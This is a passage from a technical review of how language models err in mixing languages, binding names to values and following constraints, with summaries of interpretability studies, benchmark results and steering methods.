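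*Editing neurons*, the individual units of the feed-forward layers, is more targeted. Nie and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons whose influence on confusion points fell most after multilingual training. The share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78% overall, but reached only 40% in Korean and 50% in Japanese. Accuracy on a test of logical inference fell by 1.5 points. They describe the result as on par with multilingual training for most languages, but the multilingual model produced 98% of lines in the right language. Their best way of choosing neurons also requires a multilingual model for comparison, and that model could be used instead.

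Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, subtract a language direction from the model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. This cut their index of unwanted language switching by 63% to 99% with almost no added computation.

*Masking* blocks unsuitable tokens just before the model chooses one. Zhang and colleagues use a gate, a small network that reads the model's final activation and predicts which scripts are acceptable next. In Qwen3-8B, the gate lowered the share of translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%, with no change in BLEU. It also suppressed some legitimate uses of Latin letters. On sentences where they can be appropriate, the share of translations containing them fell from 46% to 26%, below the 38% in the reference translations.

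*Preference training* teaches a model to favour a good response over a bad one. Two common methods, DPO and ORPO, compare whole responses, so they can also discourage the correct text around a single wrong word. Token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), the method of Choo and colleagues, changes the model only at the confusion point. It takes the 16 most likely tokens there, lets the model continue each one briefly, and checks whether the result is in an acceptable language. Each token then gets a training signal:

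*A*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ − *μ*) ÷ *Z*

Here *p*ᵢ is the token's probability, *R*ᵢ is its reward, *μ* is the probability-weighted average reward, and *Z* scales the signals so that their absolute values sum to 1.

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens. One is in the wrong language and has probability 0.5 and reward 0. The other two are in the right language and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a reward of 1 each. The average reward is 0.5, so the signals are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training lowers the wrong-language token's probability and raises the other two in proportion to their original probabilities, which helps preserve the model's existing preferences among acceptable words.

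The table compares the methods' results, averaged over four models and four languages. "Pass rate" is the share of responses with no wrong-language words, and "accuracy" is the average score on tests of general ability.

| Training | Pass rate, English ignored | Accuracy | Pass rate, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
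| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO's clearest advantage is that it reduces accuracy only slightly. It also had the highest average pass rate when English counted as an error, though on the cross-lingual prompts it reached 57% and DPO reached 58%. Those prompts name the output language, so they are the closest of these tests to a request like "translate the second paragraph into Portuguese".

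If a model answered that request in Spanish, neither the gate nor the pass rates in the table would reveal the error, because both distinguish languages by script. Changing the language heads' output could in principle correct it. But Lasnier and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, the strongest language head's outputs for Portuguese and Spanish were more alike than its outputs for most other language pairs, so these two languages may also be harder to separate inside the model.

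## How a model finds which value belongs to which name

A request usually names only one output language, so the model seldom has to choose between several. Names and files are different. Suppose a prompt contains this list:

> Ann owns the agenda. Joe owns the budget. Pete owns the contract. Tim owns the diary.

If the user asks for Joe's file, all four files are the right kind of answer. The model can't have learned in training which file belongs to which name, so it has to represent these pairs in its activations as it reads the list, and then use them to find "budget" from "Joe".

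### Binding IDs

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models do this with matching tags called *binding IDs*. A model reading the list above would attach one ID to both "Ann" and "agenda", a second to both "Joe" and "budget", and so on. To answer a question about Joe, it would find the file with the same ID as Joe. The IDs contain no information about Joe or budgets.

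They tested this mostly in LLaMA 30B, with prompts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. The model had to name the city where one of them lives. If the account is right, the activations should have two properties:

- **Factorisability.** The activation at each item contains only the item and its ID. Replacing the activation for the first country with one for the first country in another prompt should therefore move the first person to the new country and leave the second person where they were.
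- **Position independence.** Once the IDs are in place, the location of the items no longer matters. LLaMA models add information about position separately at every layer, so a researcher can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself.

Both predictions held. When the researchers swapped the apparent positions of the two names, or of the two countries, the model still paired each name with the same country. Countries whose apparent position moved later in the prompt became somewhat more likely as answers, regardless of which person the question was about.

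The next experiment changed the IDs directly. It assumed that a model attaches an ID by simple addition:

activation = vector for the item + vector for the binding ID

Subtracting the first country's average activations over many prompts from the second country's average cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two IDs. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's swaps their IDs. The table shows how often the model still answered in line with the text, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

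| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of IDs therefore causes a binding error almost every time. Swapping both sets makes the pairs match again and restores the correct answers.

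The IDs also carry over between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with differences measured on the same task or another one. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the original task, 80% with IDs from sentences about favourite foods, 71% with IDs from coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors, which is about the same as guessing. IDs from prompts that listed both names before both countries also transferred well (87%), so the IDs don't just mark which name and country share a sentence.

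The researchers could also make new IDs by combining existing ones. These worked if they were far enough apart, but if two IDs were close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance with two pairs.

The one clear exception to the binding-ID account was a multiple-choice task in which the model Tulu 13B had to connect each option's letter with its text. Copying the activations at the end of the option text from a prompt with the letters exchanged was enough to change almost all the answers. The account predicts no effect, since the text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. The activations for the text apparently contained the letter itself.

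### Three ways to find a value

Order can still matter despite position independence. The researchers moved activations that the model had already computed, so an ID could still stand for "second pair" and move with its item. Later work mostly interpreted binding this way, as a search by place in the list. This account works well for two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of items and found that models combine three mechanisms.

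- The *positional mechanism* works out which place in the list the question concerns and retrieves the value there. For a question about Joe, it looks up the file in the second pair.
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the name itself and retrieves the file from the pair that contains "Joe".
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a direct pointer to the answer, in this case to the word "budget".

The reflexive mechanism is needed because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Joe owns the budget", the position of "Joe" can't hold information about "budget", which comes later. So if the question is "Who owns the budget?", the model can't search for a name marked with "budget". Instead, the model copies a pointer to "Joe" to the position of "budget" as it reads the list, and then from there to the question.

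In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same items appear in different combinations. Here is one of their examples, recast with files:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann: agenda | Joe: agenda |
| Second pair | Joe: budget | Ann: contract |
| Third pair | Pete: contract | Pete: budget |
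| Fourth pair | Tim: diary | Tim: diary |
| Question | What does Tim own? | What does Ann own? |

The correct answers are "diary" and "contract". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. What the model then says depends on what was in the copied stream:

- If it contained a place, the model looks up the second pair of the original list and answers "budget".
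- If it contained the name "Ann", the model looks up Ann's file in the original list and answers "agenda".
- If it contained a pointer to "contract", the model finds that word in the original list and answers "contract".
- If the copy had no effect, the model answers "diary".

"Contract" is also the answer to the second prompt, so the researchers might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, they replaced "contract" in the second prompt with a word that was not in the original list. The model did not give the new word, which suggests that they had copied a pointer to a word the original list didn't contain. When they copied the stream one layer later, after retrieval, the model gave the new word.

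In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the model located the group only roughly. The other two mechanisms mattered more in the middle. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when it asked for the first.

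The 20% was measured with a patch that forced the mechanisms to disagree, so it is not an accuracy score. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with the stronger of the other two, the model consistently gave the item they both pointed to. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks.

The three mechanisms fit into one formula for the score of the item in place *i*:

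score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single item. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring items. The curve's width *σ* is greatest when *p* is towards the middle of the list. If *σ* were half a place, the item next to *p* would get 14% of the boost at *p*. If *σ* were three places, it would get 95%, and the positional mechanism would barely distinguish the two.

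Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights on Gemma 2 2B, then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's own on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula averaged 0.95. A version that used only an exact position averaged 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Keeping all three mechanisms but making the position exact gave 0.85, so the blur in position is part of the model's behaviour.

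Other evidence suggests that a model processes different places in a list differently. A *circuit* is a small set of connections in a model that produces most of its behaviour on a task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) looked for the circuit for each place in a list of items in boxes. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for the first item reproduced 93% of the full model's preference for the correct answer on questions about that item, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The circuits for neighbouring places shared more connections than those for distant ones.

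### How binding develops in training

Transformers have no built-in binding IDs, so models must learn them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". They then swapped the IDs and measured the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the network switched to the other value.

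The variety of the training data made the largest difference. With a vocabulary of five words, the flip rate was 23%, but with larger vocabularies it was close to 100%. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when every word had appeared in training only as a name or only as a value, which let the network rely on the word's usual role. A network without attention also reached 100%, but it received the whole sequence at once, so it did not need attention to move information between positions.

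A network can also do well on ordinary tests without learning a general mechanism. Li and Webb trained networks on a related task about repeating patterns, using a small vocabulary in which each word had a fixed role. The networks scored near the maximum on similar prompts but failed when the roles were reversed.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found a similar shortcut when they trained a transformer on short programs. The programs set variables equal to numbers or to other variables, and the model had to follow a chain of up to four steps to find a value. At first it guessed numbers at random. It then learned to favour assignments near the start of the program, and only later learned to follow the chain.

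### Several values for one name

The list of files has one value for each name, but real requests often have more than one. A prompt might say where each person was born and where they live now. The model then has to keep track of both the person and the relation for each place.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that two models of about 8 billion parameters use a kind of grid to represent the values that belong to each name. The researchers numbered the people and the relations in order of first mention, and could predict both numbers from the activation at each value. Plotted along the two directions most useful for this prediction, the values formed rows and columns, with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

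An activation's position in the grid also affected the model's answers. The researchers moved a value's activation around this plane and found that the model was most likely to give that value when the activation was in its original cell. Shifting the relation by one column made the value in the next column more likely and the original answer less likely. A small error along one direction could therefore lead the model to give the right person's birthplace instead of their current home.

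However, these tests used indirect questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which do not name the relation. The researchers chose this form because the model could answer a direct question by matching its wording to the text. The grid may therefore matter less when a user plainly states what they want.

Another problem arises when one word belongs to two pairs. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied this with sentences like these:

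> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

To say what Bob prepares, a model must connect "food" with both Alice preparing and Bob consuming. Qwen3 32B barely did better than chance on 400 such prompts, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, regularly got them wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the shared word caused the difficulty. Office requests can easily have this form, as in "Ann drafts and Joe reviews the contract".

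The failure does not seem to come from a complete inability to represent two people at one position. In lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", a probe could read Alice's trait from the activations for either description. But when asked for the name of the tall character, Qwen3 32B used only the activations for Alice's description. Changing the information about Alice at Bob's position did not affect this answer, but it did affect the answer to "Who came after Alice?".

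### When a value changes

Users also change their minds or describe a situation that changes. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a description of three boxes. Box R contained a rabbit and Box S a sock. They then told the models to swap the contents of Boxes R and S and asked what was in Box R.

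Activation patching suggested that the model leaves the original pairs alone when it reads about the swap, and takes the swap into account when it reaches the question. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer. If the model had updated both pairs as soon as it read about the swap, this information should have passed through the boxes after the swap. Information about the boxes reached the answer through the swap sentence and the question.

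The model therefore seems to convert Box R's ID into Box S's, then retrieve the object that had Box S's ID from the start. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the correct object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for 38 random heads. One group of these heads determines where the model attends. When the researchers replaced this group's attention pattern with the one from a prompt with the boxes in the opposite order, the model's score for "rabbit" rose sharply.

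Oh and Demberg compare this with the *lookback*, which Prakash and colleagues described in *Language models use lookbacks to track beliefs* (2025). In a lookback, a later token holds a pointer that matches an address at an earlier token, and attention then retrieves the content stored there. The same general process may therefore help a model track who believes what, though Prakash and colleagues studied only very short contexts.

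If the model keeps the old pairs after a change, it can still access the outdated value. If it failed to apply the swap, it would answer "rabbit", which was correct earlier in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B made no such errors when choosing among the objects in this short test, so the experiment shows how the error could happen but not how often it does.

### No candidate and the wrong candidate

A model that fails to retrieve a value may give a different value or no value at all. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, separated these failures with prompts that assign words to keys:

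1. The prompt sets KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", followed by a block of filler.
2. It sets KEY2 to another word, such as "banana", followed by a second block of the same length.
3. It asks for the value of KEY1.

The researchers compared the model's next token with a list of about 50 possible words. A *no-candidate* error is a token that is not on the list, such as a punctuation mark, and a *wrong-candidate* error is an incorrect word from the list. Only wrong-candidate errors count as binding errors here, because in a no-candidate error the model never supplies a value.

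They conclude that most failures on hard prompts are wrong-candidate errors, but this depends on the filler. Their main tests used filler that repeated the competing word 12 times, and they also tested filler made of a single repeated token. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

| Filler | Length of each block | Accuracy | Errors with no candidate | Errors with the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
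| With competing word | 256 tokens | 10.7% | 35% | 65% |
| With competing word | 512 tokens | 0.3% | 2% | 98% |
| With competing word | 1,024 tokens | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| One repeated token | 256 tokens | 2.6% | 79% | 21% |
| One repeated token | 512 tokens | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| One repeated token | 1,024 tokens | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy was 99.9% with 128-token blocks containing the competing word, so the drop with distance was sudden. It came at different block lengths in different models. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 99% with 512-token blocks, 46% with 1,024 and 0% with 2,048, while Gemma 2 2B still scored 99.8% with 1,024.

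Gemma did much worse when the prompt reassigned the same key. These prompts assign KEY three values in turn, with a block of filler after each, and the correct answer is the first value. Gemma's accuracy fell from 96% with 256-token blocks to 80% with 512 and 44% with 1,024. The extra block of filler does not explain the drop. Accuracy was 80% when the first value was about 1,500 tokens from the question, but in the two-key prompts with 1,024-token blocks, Gemma almost always found the correct value from about 2,000 tokens away.

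To locate the failure, Karim and colleagues copied the output of one late layer at a time from a successful run with random filler into a failed run with competing words. Copying the best attention layer's output restored 18% to 36% of the lost preference for the correct word, depending on the model. Copying the last feed-forward layer's output made the failed run worse in Qwen and Gemma but slightly better in Llama.

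The researchers conclude that late attention layers restore the correct value and late feed-forward layers corrupt it. Their evidence is reasonable for the claim about attention layers but weak for the one about feed-forward layers. If the feed-forward layers caused the error, replacing their output with that of a successful run should have helped, but it made performance worse in two of the three models.

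Restating the correct pair every 128 tokens after the original assignments greatly improved accuracy. With 1,024-token blocks, Qwen2.5 3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. In the prompts that reassign a key, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 44% to 97% and Qwen's from 0% to 76%. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3% on the longest of these prompts, which Karim and colleagues attribute to no-candidate errors.

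These gains are probably larger than a user could expect, because the researchers knew which pair the question would ask about and restated that pair. They planned control runs with irrelevant or false restatements but report results only for correct ones, so part of the benefit could come from repeating the format. On a more natural task with notes and 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the pair raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 82% to 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 43% to 60%. Llama had scored just 44% without filler, so distance was not its main problem.

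### Prompts that invite binding errors

Long lists are risky mainly because they contain many items. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to shorter lists until they were as long as a list of 20 groups, the balance between the mechanisms changed little. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A name in the middle of a long list is therefore the most likely to be given a wrong value, and that value most likely belongs to a neighbouring name.

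Similar names are probably risky too, but the evidence is indirect because the items in these lists were all different. In one test, the researchers patched in a name that was not in the original list. The lexical mechanism had nothing to match, and the model fell back on imprecise information about position. In a directory with two people called Alex Chen, the name would instead match two entries, and the model would have to rely on position or on a detail such as "in Legal".

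When a value changes, the model may use the wrong one because both the old and the new value stay in the prompt. Suppose a user writes "send it to Alex" and later "send the invoice to Priya". If "it" refers to the contract, the contract should still go to Alex, but the model may choose Priya because that name is more recent. If the user had meant to replace Alex, the model's preference for recent values would help. Writing "send the contract to Alex Chen in Legal" just before the model has to act removes the ambiguity and puts the name close to where the model needs it.

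The error rates above do not apply to current leading models. The near-total failures at around a thousand tokens occurred in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the two strongest models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested could handle sentences that most of the others could not. Researchers have not yet shown whether those two models use a better version of the same mechanisms or different ones.

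## Constraints that are dropped, reversed or applied to the wrong part

A constraint has parts of its own, so a model can get some of it right and still break it. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, divide each checkable constraint into a *scope* (the part of the response it governs), a *target* (what to measure there) and a *range* (the permitted values):

constraint = (scope, target, range)

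A constraint can be written as (part of the response, property, allowed values). "Keep the translation under 80 words" becomes (translation, number of words, 0 to 79), and "Do not mention the merger" becomes (whole response, mentions of the merger, exactly 0). A model can fail to follow such constraints in four ways.

| Failure | Example | Binding error? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model translates with no regard to length | No, the limit gets no value |
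| Wrong value | The model works to a limit of 180 words | Yes, the range is wrong |
| Reversal | The model makes a point of mentioning the merger | Yes, "exactly 0" has become "at least 1" |
| Wrong part or turn | The model shortens the covering note, or keeps to the limit after the user has lifted it | Yes, the scope is wrong |

A dropped constraint becomes a binding error if the operation needs a value and the model uses a default instead, as when it writes in English although the user requested another language.

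The response alone often doesn't show which failure occurred. If a 180-word translation is over the limit, the model could have forgotten the limit, misread it or miscounted. A forbidden word can appear even if the model didn't treat it as required. Most tests record only whether the response met each constraint, so their scores don't distinguish between these causes.

### Scores per constraint and per prompt

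Zhou, Lu and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2023 with IFEval. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Later tests mostly kept its two scores:

per-prompt accuracy = prompts with every constraint satisfied ÷ all prompts

per-constraint accuracy = constraints satisfied ÷ all constraints

The per-constraint score is usually higher than the per-prompt score, because breaking one constraint fails the whole prompt. But it can also be lower. If a model satisfies the only constraint in one prompt and breaks all nine in another, it scores 50% per prompt but 10% per constraint.

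IFEval no longer separates models well. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in existing tests, and they released IFBench, with 58 new ones. Mao and Chen (2026), in *IFHierBench*, added constraints on nested parts of a response. Wen and colleagues ran all three tests on the same models, with these per-prompt results:

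| Model | IFEval | IFBench | IFHierBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 88.2% | 49.3% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 36.7% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.4% | 38.3% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 31.0% | 15.0% |

Newer models do better on the hardest of these. In Mao and Chen's runs, GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 53.7% of IFHierBench prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 42.8%.

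When models can't satisfy every constraint, they drop some in a fairly regular order. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on prompts whose constraints could not all hold together. When many constraints competed, models dropped the hardest first and kept the easiest. When two constraints directly contradicted each other, models instead kept the harder one. For example, if a prompt banned the letter "r" and also set an ordering puzzle whose items all contained "r", the models solved the puzzle and broke the ban. Models may therefore be most likely to break a simple prohibition when it conflicts with the main task.

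### Constraints on one part of a response

Developers often write constraints for particular parts of a response. Mao and Chen examined prompts from open-source applications and found that 67.8% of those that specified an output format also set requirements for something nested inside it. A checker that only evaluates the response as a whole can't test whether the right part meets such a requirement. If the "Highlights" section must mention "YoY", the checker passes any response that contains "YoY", even one with no "Highlights" section.

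IFHierBench instead locates each part before checking it. Its 600 prompts are split evenly across four depths, from constraints on the whole response (depth 0) to constraints three levels down, such as a word limit on each item of a list inside a section.

| Depth | GPT-5.5, per prompt | GPT-5.5, per constraint | Gemini 3 Flash, per prompt | Gemini 3 Flash, per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 95.2% | 74.7% | 80.4% |
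| 1 | 49.3% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 59.7% | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 66.9% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

Mao and Chen conclude that accuracy falls sharply with depth. GPT-5.5's per-prompt accuracy does, but its per-constraint accuracy falls only at the first level. Deeper prompts contain more constraints, which is enough to explain why the model satisfies every constraint in fewer of them. The low scores also don't show that models put constraints in the wrong place, because the checker fails everything inside a section it can't find. One malformed heading can therefore count as many errors. Gemini's results fit this pattern, since its overall score is lower per constraint (24.1%) than per prompt (33.2%).

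Wen and colleagues' own test classifies constraints by how the part of the response they apply to is specified. The untrained Qwen3 models did best on constraints that applied to the whole response. They did worse on constraints that applied to every unit of some kind, a unit in a given position, or units that met a condition, and worst on combinations such as "the final sentence of every paragraph". Some of this decline may be unrelated to scope, since a length rule for ten titles fails if the model gets just one title's length wrong.

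A third test gives the opposite result. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write documents from an outline, with separate constraints under each section's name. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Other prompts had no outline, and their constraints applied to the whole document. The scores below are the average share of constraints satisfied. For prompts with an outline, following it counts for a tenth of the score.

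| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse on whole documents even though those prompts had far fewer constraints. Goldstein and colleagues show that the number of constraints doesn't explain the gap, but they offer no other explanation. Length may be part of the reason, because a model can break a document-wide rule in any paragraph. The section prompts also make it easy to see where each rule applies, because the rule appears directly under the name of its section. A rule about "the final sentence of every paragraph" has no such label, so the model has to work out where it applies as it writes.

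Constraints on other sections had little effect on strong models. When the number of constraints on a section was held fixed, each step up in the number on other sections lowered that section's score by 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. The rules for one section seem to interfere with another in a small model.

Goldstein and colleagues used a language model to judge constraints on content, and the judge also had trouble applying them to the right part of a response. Of the 78 responses in a sample that human annotators had marked as failures, the judge passed 68 when it saw the whole response and 45 when it saw only the relevant part. The benchmark uses the second method, so its content scores are probably still too high.

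None of these scores isolates errors of scope. LIFT's checks look only at the section that a constraint names, so a model that was asked to write one section in German would pass even if it wrote the entire document in German. To isolate scope errors, a test would also have to check the other sections and count how often German appeared in them.

### Constraints that end during a conversation

A constraint can also hold for only part of a conversation. *When Instructions Change* (2026) points out that in almost all multi-turn tests, users only add constraints, or annotators settle any conflicts in advance. Its test includes constraints that a user overrides or revokes, that have exceptions, that start only under some condition, or that expire. *SEQUOR* (2026) includes users who replace all their earlier constraints with new ones. Tests of constraints on just one speaker seem to be even rarer.

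At each turn of a conversation, *StateWise* (2026) keeps one list of active constraints and another of those the user has revoked or replaced. It scores *persistence*, the share of active constraints that the response satisfies, separately from *relapse*, a return to a constraint on the second list. A conversation succeeds only if the model satisfies every active constraint and never relapses.

Suppose a user asks for answers without bullet points, then withdraws the request two turns later. A model that ignored the request from the start omitted the constraint, which lowers persistence. A model that still avoids bullet points after the withdrawal has bound the constraint to the wrong turn. One answer without bullet points doesn't prove this, because a response can meet a revoked constraint by accident. A count of relapses therefore needs a baseline for how often that happens.

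### A direction that predicts compliance

A model's activations may show whether it will comply before it writes anything. *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four models with up to 13 billion parameters. It paired the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with each of five constraint types: required words, forbidden words, word frequency, placeholders and a fixed closing sentence. This way, the constraint type could not be inferred from the task.

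The researchers let each model respond, checked the result with a program, and trained a linear probe to predict success or failure from the activations. They tested the probe in two ways:

- **New tasks.** They trained on 70 of the tasks and tested on the other 30, with the same constraint types in both. From activations at the end of the prompt, the AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model.
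- **New constraint types.** They trained on four types and tested on the fifth. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, about the same as guessing. Training on a wider set of 25 types didn't help.

Heo and colleagues take the first result as evidence that models may internally represent whether they will comply. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the constraint type and predicts failure for the types the model tends to fail. Suppose two types are equally common and the model satisfies one 90% of the time and the other 40%. A probe that detects only the type would have an AUROC of 0.77. Success rates did differ between types, and one model never failed on word frequency. A reliance on constraint type would also explain why the probe is useless for a type it wasn't trained on.

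*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found such an effect in a study of conflicting instructions. A classifier given only basic facts about the prompt, such as the constraint type, predicted which instruction the model would follow with 80% balanced accuracy. A compliance probe should therefore have to beat such a baseline or work within a single constraint type.

Asking the model may also work better than probing it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict which ingredients a model would leave out of its recipes. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, and the model's answer to a direct question was right 87.8%. These omissions were the model's own habits, though, not limits set by a user.

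Heo and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction. Success rates rose by 2 to 6 percentage points (from 58% to 64% in Mistral 7B, for example), with no loss in response quality. Random directions lowered success in all four models. Most of these runs tested the direction on the same prompts it was trained on, but a direction trained on separate prompts did only slightly worse.

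The researchers found that rewording prompts moved the activations along this direction more than making the constraint easier or the task more familiar did. They conclude that phrasing matters more to compliance than difficulty does. The comparison used 20 prompts about forbidden words and measured only the activations, so it doesn't show that rewording changed what the models did.

### Steering carries the type better than the value

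Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate steering vector for each kind of constraint from requests with and without it. For format constraints, they adjusted the strength at each token:

*c* = average of (*x*⁺ · *u*) − *x* · *u*

Here *u* is the constraint's direction, *x*⁺ is the residual stream on prompts that state the constraint, and *x* is the current stream. Adding *c* times *u* brings the current stream's component along *u* to its usual value on prompts that state the constraint.

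When the prompt didn't mention the format, an average of about 10% of responses met the constraint by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. Steering also significantly helped two of the four models when the prompt did state the format.

The method did poorly when the constraint had a specific value. One type of constraint required the response to end with a given sentence, which differed from prompt to prompt. The vector was an average over many such prompts, so it probably lost the particular sentence. For length, Stolfo and colleagues built a general vector for brevity rather than trying to encode a number. It made models more likely to keep within limits that ranged from one to five sentences.

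The researchers needed a separate vector for each word. The vector for "do not use this word" made the forbidden word *more* likely, evidently because it represented the word more strongly than the prohibition. They fixed this by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

Later work has made steering stronger without removing this limit. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a written instruction changes activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others. They trained a small function to set the steering strength at each token. On the same format constraints, with no instruction in the prompt, the all-layer version of their method reached 61% to 72% accuracy, compared with 20% to 39% for their reproduction of Stolfo and colleagues' method. Written instructions reached 62% to 86%.

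Five of the format types need a value, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector can't supply. The all-layer version beat written instructions in one of the four models when those types were included, and in three when they were excluded.

Another approach strengthens the instruction's own words, which should preserve its values. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, scale up the attention keys of the instruction's tokens, then weaken or cancel the change at any step where it would produce a word to which the unsteered model assigns a low probability. This raised per-prompt accuracy on IFEval from 73.5% to 78.8%. The check matters because overemphasizing a constraint can make the model do the task badly. On maths problems with a required format, an earlier method achieved 99% compliance with the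 format but lowered the share of correct answers from 83% to 48%. Kang and Kim's method also achieved 99% compliance, with 87% of answers correct, although including a few examples in the prompt did equally well.

### Finding what "not" applies to

To obey a prohibition, a model has to notice the negation and work out which words it covers. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested these two steps separately in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". The models were given ten examples without an instruction, then a sentence with a new combination of words. The researchers tested four formats for giving the scope and compared the models with simple heuristics.

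| What the model had to give | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| The words in its scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| The sentence with the scope in brackets | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| The last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| A 1 or 0 for each token, in or out of scope | 0% | 0% | 55.7% |

The models don't apply negation systematically to new sentences. Only Qwen clearly beat the heuristics, and only in two formats. Its accuracy also fell from 76% when copying out the scope of a negation to 33% when naming the scope's last word. A model that could identify scope in general should do both about equally well.

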